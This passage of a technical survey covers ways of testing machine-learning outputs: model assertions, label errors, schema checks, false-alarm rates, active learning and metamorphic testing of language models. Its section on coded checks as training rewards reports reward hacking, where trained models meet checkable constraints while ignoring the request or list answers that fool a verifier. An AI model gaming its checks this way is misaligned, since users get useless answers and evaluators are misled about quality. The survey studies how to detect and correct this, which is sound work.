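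For comparison, the researchers used a hand-written consistency rule from the 2020 work on model assertions. The rule did not rank its flags, so they ordered them in two ways, by the model's confidence and at random. The table shows how many of the top ten candidates were real missing objects.

| Data | Fixy | Rule, ordered by confidence | Rule, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 69% | 39% | 32% |
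| Researchers' own | 76% | 71% | 49% |

The paper's claim that Fixy achieves up to twice the precision comes from comparing it with the rule's flags in random order on the Lyft data. Sorting those flags by confidence takes almost no effort, and compared with the sorted flags, Fixy's precision was 1.8 times as high on the Lyft data and only very slightly higher on the researchers' own data. The result on the researchers' data comes from a single scene that had failed an audit.

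The 69% also covers only the Lyft scenes in which the researchers had found errors. A team running Fixy on new data would not know which scenes had errors. If Fixy had returned as many candidates per scene for the other 14 scenes, all of them false alarms, its precision over all 46 scenes would have been about 48%.

Recall was much higher than in Kang and colleagues' test on Scale's labels. The researchers searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the labellers had missed. Fixy had ranked 18 of these (75%) among its top ten candidates for each class. One was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, that the organisation's own auditors had also missed. The 75% figure comes from a single scene, which the researchers believe is typical.

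Fixy did better at finding model errors that hand-written rules had missed. In five Lyft scenes, 82% of its top ten candidates were real errors, compared with 42% for predictions chosen by the model's uncertainty.

### When the existing labels share a mistake

Methods that learn from existing labels can also learn the mistakes in them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Nobody had properly defined the boundaries between categories, so labellers made the same mistakes repeatedly. People often look for label errors by training a model on the labels and checking where its predictions differ from the labels. Here the model learned the mistakes and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence, and the audit concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

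Fixy is less exposed to this problem because it learns volumes and speeds, which stay roughly right even if labellers miss many vehicles. But it can find a missing object only if the detection model has detected it. If labellers consistently leave out distant cyclists, a model trained on their labels may learn to miss them too. A hand-written rule about physical plausibility does not depend on the labels in this way.

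Missing objects are still the main label error in widely used image datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four of these datasets. The number of objects rose by 40% in the relabelled part of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 60% in KITTI, a driving dataset. Part of the increase comes from regions that the original labellers had deliberately ignored, and many of the added objects are tiny. In COCO, the researchers counted 16,219 missing objects, but only 2,685 when they required a height of at least 40 pixels and strong agreement among annotators. They also found that current methods for detecting label errors performed poorly on these real errors, although they had worked well on artificial ones.

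### Schema checks

Many teams already run a simpler check on their data, called a schema check. A schema describes what each column of a table may contain, and the check finds entries that do not fit. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argued that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from a better model. Google's TensorFlow software includes a tool for schema checks.

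| Schema check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Column type | A yes-or-no column, stored as 0 or 1, contains a 2 |
| Missing value | A railway track has no track number |
| Range | A passenger's age is 212 |

The first example is an anomaly that TensorFlow's tool reports. The second is from the rail dataset, where Freund and colleagues used schema checks alongside rules about the physical world.

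A schema check tests whether an entry is allowed, whereas most model assertions test whether an output makes sense given the input or other outputs. Suppose a car's box disappears for one frame. The output passes the schema check because every number in the file has the right type and lies within its range, but it breaks the flicker rule. Schemas are also of little use for images and sound, since almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image.

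TensorFlow's tool can create a schema from existing data. This saves work, but the developer needs to review the schema, because one based on faulty data may accept the same faults later.

The ride-hailing and delivery company Grab runs such checks on live data. InfoQ's *Grab Adds Real-Time Data Quality Monitoring to Its Platform* (2025) reports that the system monitors more than 100 important data streams. According to Grab's engineers, users write a rule for a field, such as a pattern that an identifier must match, and the software turns it into a database query for records that break the rule. It then sends the stream's owners a count of bad records and a link to examples. A language model suggests rules, because writing hundreds by hand would overwhelm users. The engineers call these rules "semantic", but each covers a single field, so they are close to schema checks. Grab was still planning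 to add rules that compare several fields. The engineers do not say how many errors the system has found or how often it raises false alarms.

### A million records a day

In a large log, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms to check. If a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of correct records, a log of a million records a day produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each day's records also contain 50 real errors and the rule catches 40 of them, only about 4% of the flagged records are real errors.

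| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real errors caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 40 | 80% |

At the highest rate, someone who reads 100 random flags will find about four real errors. Catching all 50 errors instead of 40 would raise the share of flags that are real errors only from 4% to 5%, so reducing false alarms helps far more.

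The same problem arises in computer security, where break-ins are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that staff would then ignore the alarms altogether.

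The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how many errors the data contains. Even if 4% of the flags in the rail dataset had been false, the rules would have wrongly flagged only about 0.09% of the correct entries. That is nearly the same false-alarm rate as in the first row of the table, but at least 96% of the rail flags were real because 2% of the entries were wrong.

Grouping related flags reduces manual review. For example, a parked excavator may break a height rule in hundreds of frames, but a reviewer needs to look at it only once.

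The total number of flags can also reveal a problem that no single flag shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A single mention is harmless, so reviewing each one would have been pointless. But a count over ChatGPT's responses showed that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

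OpenAI later grouped the goblin mentions by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic. This led OpenAI to find a training reward that favoured answers with such creatures. The analysis was possible only because the company could match each response to a personality setting.

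The company also searched the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning a listed creature would have deleted good training data.

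## Using the failures to retrain the model

A team that knows which outputs are wrong can train the model on better answers to the same inputs. Kang and colleagues tried two ways of getting those answers. In one, people label a selection of the flagged data. In the other, software derives a corrected label from the rule that the output broke, without human labeling.

### Choosing which flagged data to label

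A log usually holds far more flagged frames than a team can pay people to label. Teams often choose frames by uncertainty sampling, which picks those where the model was least confident. Choosing by rules is more complicated, because a frame can break several rules at once and one rule can flag thousands of frames.

Ideally, the team would measure how much each frame improves the model, but that would mean labelling every frame and retraining the model each time. Kang and colleagues made three assumptions to avoid this: frames with similar severity scores are interchangeable, more severe problems are more useful to label, and a model that breaks fewer rules is more accurate. Their algorithm, BAL, treats the rules a little like slot machines, where a gambler has to find out which machines pay best while still playing. It works in rounds:

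1. In the first round, pick flagged frames at random, with an equal chance for each rule. People label them, and the team retrains the model.
2. Run the rules again and calculate how far each rule's number of violations has fallen.
3. Spend a quarter of the next round's budget evenly across the rules.
4. Divide the rest in proportion to the falls. Within each rule, favour the frames with higher severity scores.
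5. If no rule's violations have fallen by at least 1%, use random or uncertainty sampling for that round instead.

Suppose the team can label 120 frames in the second round. With these invented counts, BAL would on average divide them as follows:

| Rule | Violations before and after round one | Fall | Even share | Share by fall | Total frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 1,000, then 800 | 20% | 10 | 60 | 70 |
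| Appear | 500, then 450 | 10% | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Overlap | 200, then 200 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A falling count suggests that the model is learning from labels of that kind. The ten frames for the overlap rule keep BAL from dropping it too early, since the rule's count might start to fall after a few more labels.

The third assumption is the weakest. A detector that draws no boxes never breaks the flicker or overlap rule. But the harm in BAL is limited because the rules only decide which frames people see, and the model still learns from human labels.

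### How many labels BAL saved

The researchers scored their object detectors by mean average precision, which is a per-class score averaged over all classes. To score one class, such as cars, one sorts the model's boxes by confidence and counts a box as right if it overlaps a real car closely enough. One then adds up the precision so far at each right box and divides the sum by the number of real cars. Suppose a scene has four cars and the model's boxes, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong and right, so it misses one car. The precision at the three right boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 69 on a scale of 0 to 100. Benchmarks differ in the details of this calculation.

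On street video, Kang and colleagues labelled 100 frames in each of five rounds and tested the model on 25,000 frames from a different day. BAL reached a score of 62 with 40% fewer labels than random or uncertainty sampling, and by the fifth round it scored 1.5 points higher than both. The researchers compare this with doubling a detector's depth, which doubles the computation and gains 1.7 points on a standard benchmark.

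The 40% figure is rough because the researchers ran each video trial only twice and added labels 100 frames at a time. BAL also beat both methods on driving scenes, over eight trials. However, the paper claims that BAL had an advantage over sampling evenly from the flagged frames only by the last round, so a team might get much of the benefit from even sampling alone. On heart recordings, the researchers had only one rule, so they had no need to divide the labelling budget between rules. Labelling the flagged recordings did better than random sampling but only matched uncertainty sampling.

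### Labels that come from the rule

For some rules, a program can infer the probable correct output. If a property should stay constant, such as a tracked object's class, the program can use the most common value, as in the television news example. If a car vanishes for one frame, the program can add a box at the average of its positions in the frames just before and after. The developer has to write the code that fills such gaps, because the right method depends on the application. On the driving scenes, Kang and colleagues used the LIDAR model's boxes to create labels for the camera model.

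They then retrained each model on the corrected outputs. For the street video, they used 1,000 frames: 750 that had broken the flicker rule and 250 picked at random.

| Task | Measure | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street video | Mean average precision | 34.4 | 49.9 | 45% |
| Driving scenes | Mean average precision | 10.6 | 14.1 | 33% |
| Heart rhythms | Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.1% | 2% |

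The paper's text gives the gain on video as 46.4%, but its figures imply 45.1%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since the unrounded scores could give a gain of at most 45.4%.

The gain on video is large for a method that needs no new human labels. But the model had trained only on still photographs, so some of the improvement may have come from training on video from the same street. A comparison with a model retrained on its own uncorrected outputs would have separated the two effects. Training on human labels also gave better results, with the same type of model scoring above 62 in the BAL experiment using at most 500 labelled frames. On the driving scenes, the camera model needed no new labels only because people had already labelled 350 scenes to train the LIDAR model.

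Correction labels can also make a model worse. Suppose a model calls a van a "car" in eight frames out of ten. The majority rule would change the two correct labels to "car", and retraining on them would push the model to call the van a "car" in every frame. The test would then find no violations, even though the model had become less accurate on vans.

### Training on some tests and scoring on others

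A developer can go further and train the model directly to pass its tests. The main objection is that the model may learn patterns specific to the tests instead of the skill they are meant to check. For example, a model trained on the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." could pass by learning that short sentences starting with "I didn't" are negative, and still fail on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

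In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) measured how far this happens. They trained versions of BERT on the CheckList suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, turning each type of test into a training penalty. Minimum functionality tests already have right answers, so they work like ordinary labelled examples. For an invariance test, the penalty grows as the model's two outputs move apart. For a directional test, the penalty is −ln(1 − ε), where ε is how far the output moved in the wrong direction. If the model's confidence should not rise but goes from 0.6 to 0.8, ε is 0.2 and the penalty is about 0.22.

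The researchers then scored the models on four kinds of test they had not trained on: new cases of behaviours covered in training, and tests of what had been left out of training, which was either a single behaviour, a whole class of behaviours (such as everything about negation), or a whole type of test (such as all invariance tests). The table gives results for models that first learned the ordinary task and then trained on a mixture of ordinary data and tests. Each score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate and the result on the ordinary benchmark, an average that is low if either is low.

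| What the score covers | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no training on tests | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| New cases of familiar behaviours | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| A behaviour left out of training | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| A class of behaviours left out | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |
| A type of test left out | 71.9 | 75.3 | 62.9 |

Tests of familiar behaviours alone show gains of about 20 points on every task. On reading comprehension, almost all of that gain disappears when the behaviour is new, and the model does worse than before retraining when the class is new. On sentiment, the model gains 7 points even on new classes. The objection is therefore mostly right for reading comprehension but only partly right for sentiment.

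The results were worse when the second stage of training used tests alone. The reading model's share of exactly right answers on the ordinary benchmark fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, yet its combined score implies that it still passed roughly 90% of the familiar tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that some of these models answered ordinary questions with the first word of the text, a full stop or nothing. A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test. Mixing in ordinary data largely prevented the drop in benchmark scores, and the reading model in the table kept a score of 83.4%.

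Retraining also caused problems when paired tests had opposite answers. In the duplicate-question tests, for example, swapping two names changes the meaning of some questions but not others. A model trained on only one kind of question tended to give the same answer to the other kind, because the sentences look alike. A developer who trains on only one test in such a pair may therefore create a new fault.

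The researchers said in 2023 that they did not recommend training on behavioural tests with the methods then available. BERT is small by today's standards, but later work on much larger models has found related problems.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Users of language models often add constraints that code can check, such as "use at most five sentences" or "mention this word three times". A popular benchmark, IFEval, tests 25 kinds of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had fitted their models to those 25, so they wrote 58 new constraints, including "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences". They combined these with user requests to make IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts.

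Many leading models scored above 80% on the old constraints, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50% on the new ones. The researchers attributed the gap to overfitting, which is probably part of the explanation. But they had also chosen the new constraints to be challenging, so the gap does not measure overfitting alone.

The researchers then used the checks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers trained on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, and kept the 58 in IFBench for testing. On the familiar constraints, the standard release of Tülu 3, an open model, scored 82.4, and their version scored 92.2. On the new ones, the score rose from 28.9 to about 45 (the paper gives both 45.9 and 44.6).

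The model improved on constraints it had never trained on, which is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. Variety in the training constraints seems to matter. A model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the tested range. Training on a range wider than the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range, or better.

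But the quality of the answers fell. The score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests, dropped from 33.5 to 21.3 after this training. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the answer had to include certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold type but never worked out a price.

Scores on the new constraints have since risen far above 50%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a page of independently measured results, lists Grok 4.3 as the best model, at 83.3%. The constraints are now public, so developers may have trained on similar ones. The score still doesn't measure whether the model answered the request.

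### Coded checks as training rewards

Developers now use such checks widely in training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, includes 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each, all checkable by Python code. The usual reward is the share of constraints that the answer meets:

reward = (1/n) · Σ vᵢ(cᵢ, y)

Here y is the answer, cᵢ is one of the n constraints, and vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets cᵢ and 0 if not. The formula does not include the user's actual request, so an answer that ignores the request can still get the maximum score.

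Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the effect on five small models. On IFBench, training with this reward raised the average share of prompts whose constraints the models met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a constraint can make any answer worse. That would not explain why quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts whose constraints the models had already met before training.

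Larger models show the same weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a good explanation, which three language models rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2.00. That reply met the constraint and would have counted as a success on the benchmark.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Pyatkin and colleagues' training constraints. Its IFBench score rose by 16.0 points, but its median answer length fell during training from 114 words to 28.5 and later to 18. Its score fell by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF, a benchmark whose expert-written criteria also cover content.

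One remedy is to add the missing part to the reward. Goldstein and colleagues wrote different training tasks, in which a language model also checks whether each section of a document covers the required content. Answers no longer collapsed, and the AdvancedIF score rose by 0.9 points. However, the model still improved mostly on what the reward measured. It gained nearly 40 points on the researchers' own benchmark, which uses the same kind of checks as the training, but only 0.8 points on IFBench.

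Yoon and colleagues found a training signal that needs less computation. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without, and the software calculates how probable the model finds each answer given the request alone. During training, an answer that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus if its probability lies between those two values. An answer above the range gets no bonus, because repetitive text is also highly probable. When the researchers rewarded probability without this upper limit, one model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or parts of words), and their quality fell by half.

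With both limits, average quality stayed at 4.59, but the models met the constraints on only 34.6% of prompts, keeping less than half of the gain from the plain reward. Pyatkin and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 by adding a general quality score to their reward. Their AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the score on new constraints was only 30. Part of the original gain probably came from sacrificing answer quality.

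A stricter test can also help. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that asked for a rule explaining why some trains go east. Some models just listed the eastbound trains, which passed a test that checked only each train's direction. The researchers then renamed the trains and applied the same answer. A rule such as "trains with a red car go east" still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. A model trained with this invariance test as its reward did not learn the shortcut.

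### Keeping some rules out of training

The practical reply to the objection is to reserve some rules and templates for testing. A random split of the test cases is not enough, because cases from one template are nearly identical. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured 20-point gains on familiar behaviours, using cases the models had never seen.

The training and test sets should therefore use different templates, and preferably cover different skills. A team with eight negation templates might train on five and hold out the other three for testing, along with every test about the order of events. Suppose the failure rate then falls from 40% to 2% on the five training templates. If it falls from 40% to 10% on the other three, the model has probably learned something general about negation. If it falls only to 37%, the model has mostly learned the five templates. When two tests form a pair with opposite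 answers and one is in the training set, the other is a good way to detect whether the model has learned a shortcut.

Retraining can damage a model in ways that the rules held back for testing don't detect. The models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained got better at following constraints they had never seen, but their answers got worse. A team therefore also needs its ordinary metric and some measure of whether the outputs still serve their purpose, even if that means reading a sample by hand.

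Held-out rules also become less reliable as tests when a team reuses them. If a team trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the held-out rules, that version's score is likely to be too high because the same rules were used to choose it. Once the team adds a failed rule to the next training set, it can no longer use that rule as a held-out test. A team that retrains often therefore has to keep writing new rules.

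## False alarms and missed errors

These tests can flag correct answers as errors and miss wrong ones. Cho and colleagues measured how often each happens by running 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue on three language models.

### Half a million tests

The experiment covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text (relation extraction). For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 texts from a labeled public dataset. Ordinary code made the simple alterations, such as adding spaces, and a language model made the harder ones, such as paraphrases. The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model. Hermes 2 also wrote the paraphrases, which may have slightly improved or worsened its own results.

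Each test group consisted of an original input, one or more altered versions and the model's outputs. The models broke the rule in 18% of the 561,267 groups. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Failure rates varied far more by rule than by model, ranging from 0% to 80% for single rules.

The cautious rule about chains of implication almost never failed. The 80% failure rate came from a rule for relation extraction. Under this rule, if a tester swaps two names in a one-way relationship, the model must give the opposite relationship. Some of these failures are probably false alarms, because several answers can be right. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a program may report a mismatch between two correct answers. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists this rule among those with few false alarms. The researchers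 checked about nine of its failures by hand, which is little evidence for or against that claim.

### Checking the failures by hand

To find out how many failures were real errors, the researchers drew three at random for each combination of model, task and rule. This gave 967 failures, although the paper's introduction says 937. After comparing the inputs and outputs, they judged 62% to be real errors and 38% to be false alarms.

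In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe one failure they count as real. GPT-4o had to name geological features formed by glaciers, using only a passage that said "the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque". It answered "unknown", but changed its answer to "cirque" when the researchers added random spaces to the text. They consider the second answer wrong because the passage describes where glaciers form, not what they produce. Glaciers do carve cirques, so the second answer is true, but it ignores the instruction to use only the passage. The change is a failure whichever answer one prefers, because extra spaces should not affect the answer.

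The 62% precision is well below the 88% to 100% that Kang and colleagues found for their model assertions. A developer running all 36 rules would get a different precision, because the sample gave every rule equal weight, however often it failed. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and task.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) concludes that false alarms are as much of a problem with LLMs as they were with older language software. They may be a bigger problem with LLMs. Cho and colleagues list 15 earlier studies, and in 13 of them even the highest false-alarm rate was 38% or lower. The comparison is loose because the earlier studies used other tasks and often only a few rules.

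### Alterations that change the meaning

The most common cause of false alarms was a badly altered input. In one case, a program that imitates spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The rule required the same answer to both questions, but failing to recognise "apitpul" as "capital" would hardly be a fault in the model.

An alteration can also change too little. One relation in the catalogue replaces keywords with unrelated terms and requires a different output. If the program picks a word that doesn't affect the answer, a good model will give the same answer as before and break the rule.

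Researchers can change a statement's meaning by mistake when they reword it. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) tested models on reworded mathematical theorems. Their introduction treats "√x > 0 for every real number x" and "0 ≤ √x" as equivalent, but only the second is true when x is 0. The ">" is presumably a misprint, because a table in the paper gives the first statement with "≥". A test that used the misprinted pair would penalise a model for correctly distinguishing the two statements.

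In some fields, developers can prove that a relation is valid. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that people usually guess relations, extract them from existing material or crowd-source them, so the relations may be wrong. Optimisation is an exception because some relations follow from its mathematics. For example, if a delivery company gets an extra van that it can leave unused, its cheapest plan cannot become more expensive.

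*LGMT* (2026) brings some of this rigour to language by altering a logical formula and then expressing it as a sentence. The alteration is logically exact, but the sentence may not mean the same as the formula, or the software may misread the model's answer. The paper's "false report rate" is the number of these two kinds of mistake divided by the number of failures checked by hand.

### Comparisons that miss equivalent answers

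Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity program did not recognise that "unknown" meant the same as another way of declining to answer. In relation extraction, 24% arose because the two answers differed but were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another caused no such problems, because the model chooses one of three labels, which code can compare exactly. A developer who can restrict a model to a short list of answers therefore avoids one source of false alarms.

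Poor comparisons of answers may also have exaggerated how sensitive language models are to prompt wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers phrased differently.

### Errors that the rules missed

The datasets had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether each original answer was right. The table shows the approximate share of test groups in each category.

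| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule held | 53% | 27% |
| Rule broken | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the groups. In about 10% of all groups, the original answer was wrong and the rule failed, so a typical rule flagged roughly a quarter of the wrong answers and missed the rest.

In the 11% of groups where the rule failed but the original answer was right, the model probably answered the altered input incorrectly. The labels covered only the original inputs, so they could not have revealed these errors. Some of these failures must be false alarms, however, because a model can answer a question correctly and then fail on a garbled version of it.

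The results for each task show a further weakness. The last two columns below come from the paper's rounded figures, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Task | Original answers wrong | Rule broken when original was right | Rule broken when original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29% | 18% | 21% |
| Question answering | 24% | 12% | 13% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 27% | 28% |
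| Relation extraction | 87% | 31% | 34% |

Within each task, the tests failed almost as often on right answers as on wrong ones. A failure is therefore very weak evidence that the original answer was wrong, though it may be good evidence that the alteration confuses the model. Tests like these are not a reliable way to pick out the wrong answers in a log.

The 87% figure for relation extraction is probably too high, because the researchers compared each answer with a single label even when several could be right. On the other tasks, the rules flagged only about 18% of the wrong answers.

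Running more rules would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Suppose each rule flags 25% of wrong answers and 17% of right ones, roughly the overall averages in the experiment. If ten such rules flagged answers independently, 94% of the wrong answers and about 85% of the right ones would get at least one flag. In practice the rules are not independent, and some errors get past all of them.

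### Models that are wrong every time

An invariance test can detect a wrong answer only if the model's answer changes. If a model consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it passes every test that rewords the question. Cho and colleagues think this explains many of the missed errors, since a model that answers the original input wrongly often gives a similar wrong answer to the altered one.

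Tan, Sun and colleagues studied a closely related error in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers to the same question all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A better model's remaining errors may therefore be harder to find by checking for consistency.

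The researchers also tested a detector that treats varied answers as a sign of error. They measured the chance that it ranked a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The chance was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The poor result for self-consistent errors follows largely from their definition, because the answers are all the same and the detector has no variation to find.

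Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore reveal many errors that rewording the question might not, though it would not show which model was wrong.

Stability can increase as quality falls. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 19 science and mathematics problems and altered each problem in several ways. They scored each answer by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, and called it stable if altering the problem changed its score by less than 0.05.

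| Model | Quality score | Stable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.514 | 79.6% |

Qwen3 30B was the most stable of all seven models but had the lowest quality score of these four. The researchers concluded that larger models are more fragile, but the larger Hermes model was more stable than the smaller one. The evidence for either pattern is weak because there were only 19 problems. Text similarity is also a crude measure of whether a solution is correct.

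### Do the failures repeat?

Language models answer with some randomness, so a single failure might be due to chance. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing groups nine more times with the same altered texts. Across the ten runs, including the first, 62% of the groups failed at least six times and 28% failed every time.

The researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern. This is reasonable for an overall failure rate, which averages over thousands of groups. But a single failure is less reliable, because 38% of the groups they reran failed in no more than half of the runs. They did not rerun the groups that had passed, some of which would probably have failed on another attempt.

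Repeating a test is a poor way to separate real errors from false alarms. Among the failures that the researchers had checked by hand, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms occurred in all ten runs. False alarms caused by bad alterations were the most persistent, with 46% occurring every time, because an altered word such as "apitpul" is equally hard to read in every run. For the various kinds of false alarm caused by poor comparisons, only 0% to 11% occurred every time, because the model often phrased its answer differently on a later run and the comparison then succeeded.

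A team that kept only failures seen in all ten runs would therefore discard nearly four fifths of the real errors and keep almost half of the false alarms caused by bad alterations.

### Filtering out invalid alterations

Checking the altered inputs themselves is more effective. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested a filter that does this on small models that classified film reviews, news stories and software issues. They found the word that most influenced a model's prediction, then deleted it or had a language model replace it with a weaker one. In other tests, they inserted misleading words.

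Their filter has two parts. The first uses a separate model to estimate the probability that the original text implies the altered text, and the probability of the reverse. Both must exceed 0.08. The second rejects an alteration if it makes the text much less natural, as measured by GPT-2, an older language model.

The filter greatly changed the results. For a small model called DistilBERT, deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed the prediction in 17.57% of cases. Only 1.71% of cases both changed the prediction and passed the filter. The filter also reversed the ranking of the methods:

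| Alteration | Prediction changed | Prediction changed and alteration passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the most influential word | 17.57% | 1.71% |
| Have a language model weaken it | 7.10% | 2.54% |

A developer who looked only at the unfiltered figures would have chosen deletion, which produced more failures but fewer usable ones. The better method takes about 4.7 seconds per alteration instead of 0.2.

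Human reviewers judged that 74% of the texts with a deleted word kept their label, but only 44% read naturally. The filter therefore removes many clumsy texts whose label is still correct, so the drop to 1.71% does not mean that all the other failures were false alarms. Whether a model should handle clumsy text depends on what its users write.

Reviewers also checked the part of the filter that compares meanings. Of the 189 alterations it accepted, 179 (94.7%) kept their label. It also rejected 66 that kept their label, more than a quarter of all such alterations in the sample. Some invalid alterations can still get through. The paper gives the example of changing "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." According to the printed scores, this change passes both parts of the filter, although it arguably turns praise into criticism.

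Thomas and Thomas used a different method. They flagged a rewording of a theorem as suspect if at least six of nine models answered the original correctly but got the reworded version wrong. In their own data, they audited 15 rewordings that replaced connecting phrases such as "if and only if", and 7 were wrong.

They then applied the method to MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, using four models and requiring three to fail. The audit cost less than $10 and found 4 incorrect rewordings in 129 groups of questions. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, so a 3% error rate in the tests was enough to change the ranking.

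The drawback is that models can share a weakness. A valid rewording that most of them get wrong would look like a bad one, but it might be the most useful test in the set, so someone should read the flagged cases before deleting them.

### Choosing which rules to run

Running every rule on every input costs money because each test needs at least one extra call to the model. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) used search algorithms to choose from 240 relations. The algorithms looked for groups of 3 to 30 tests that found many failures with little text to process. Each test combined up to four alterations.

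Choosing rules by failure rate alone would favour those that garble the input. The researchers therefore multiplied the failure rate by a score for how closely the altered text resembled the original. In their example, a mild alteration has a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87, which gives 0.29. A severe one has a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11, which gives 0.07, so it ranks lower.

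All four search algorithms did better than random search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, for both sentiment and summarisation. The algorithm that did best overall also took the most computing time. The similarity score prevents only some false alarms, because adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

As a simpler approach, Terragni suggests that working teams start with five to ten relations that suit the system and track their failure rates over time. If false alarms stay roughly constant, a sudden rise in failures probably reflects a change in the model. The team has to reuse the same altered inputs, since new ones could change the number of false alarms.

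### How newer models fare

Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models that are now old, and nobody has repeated the full experiment on current ones. Smaller studies suggest that newer models still fail many such tests, though the results depend heavily on the task.

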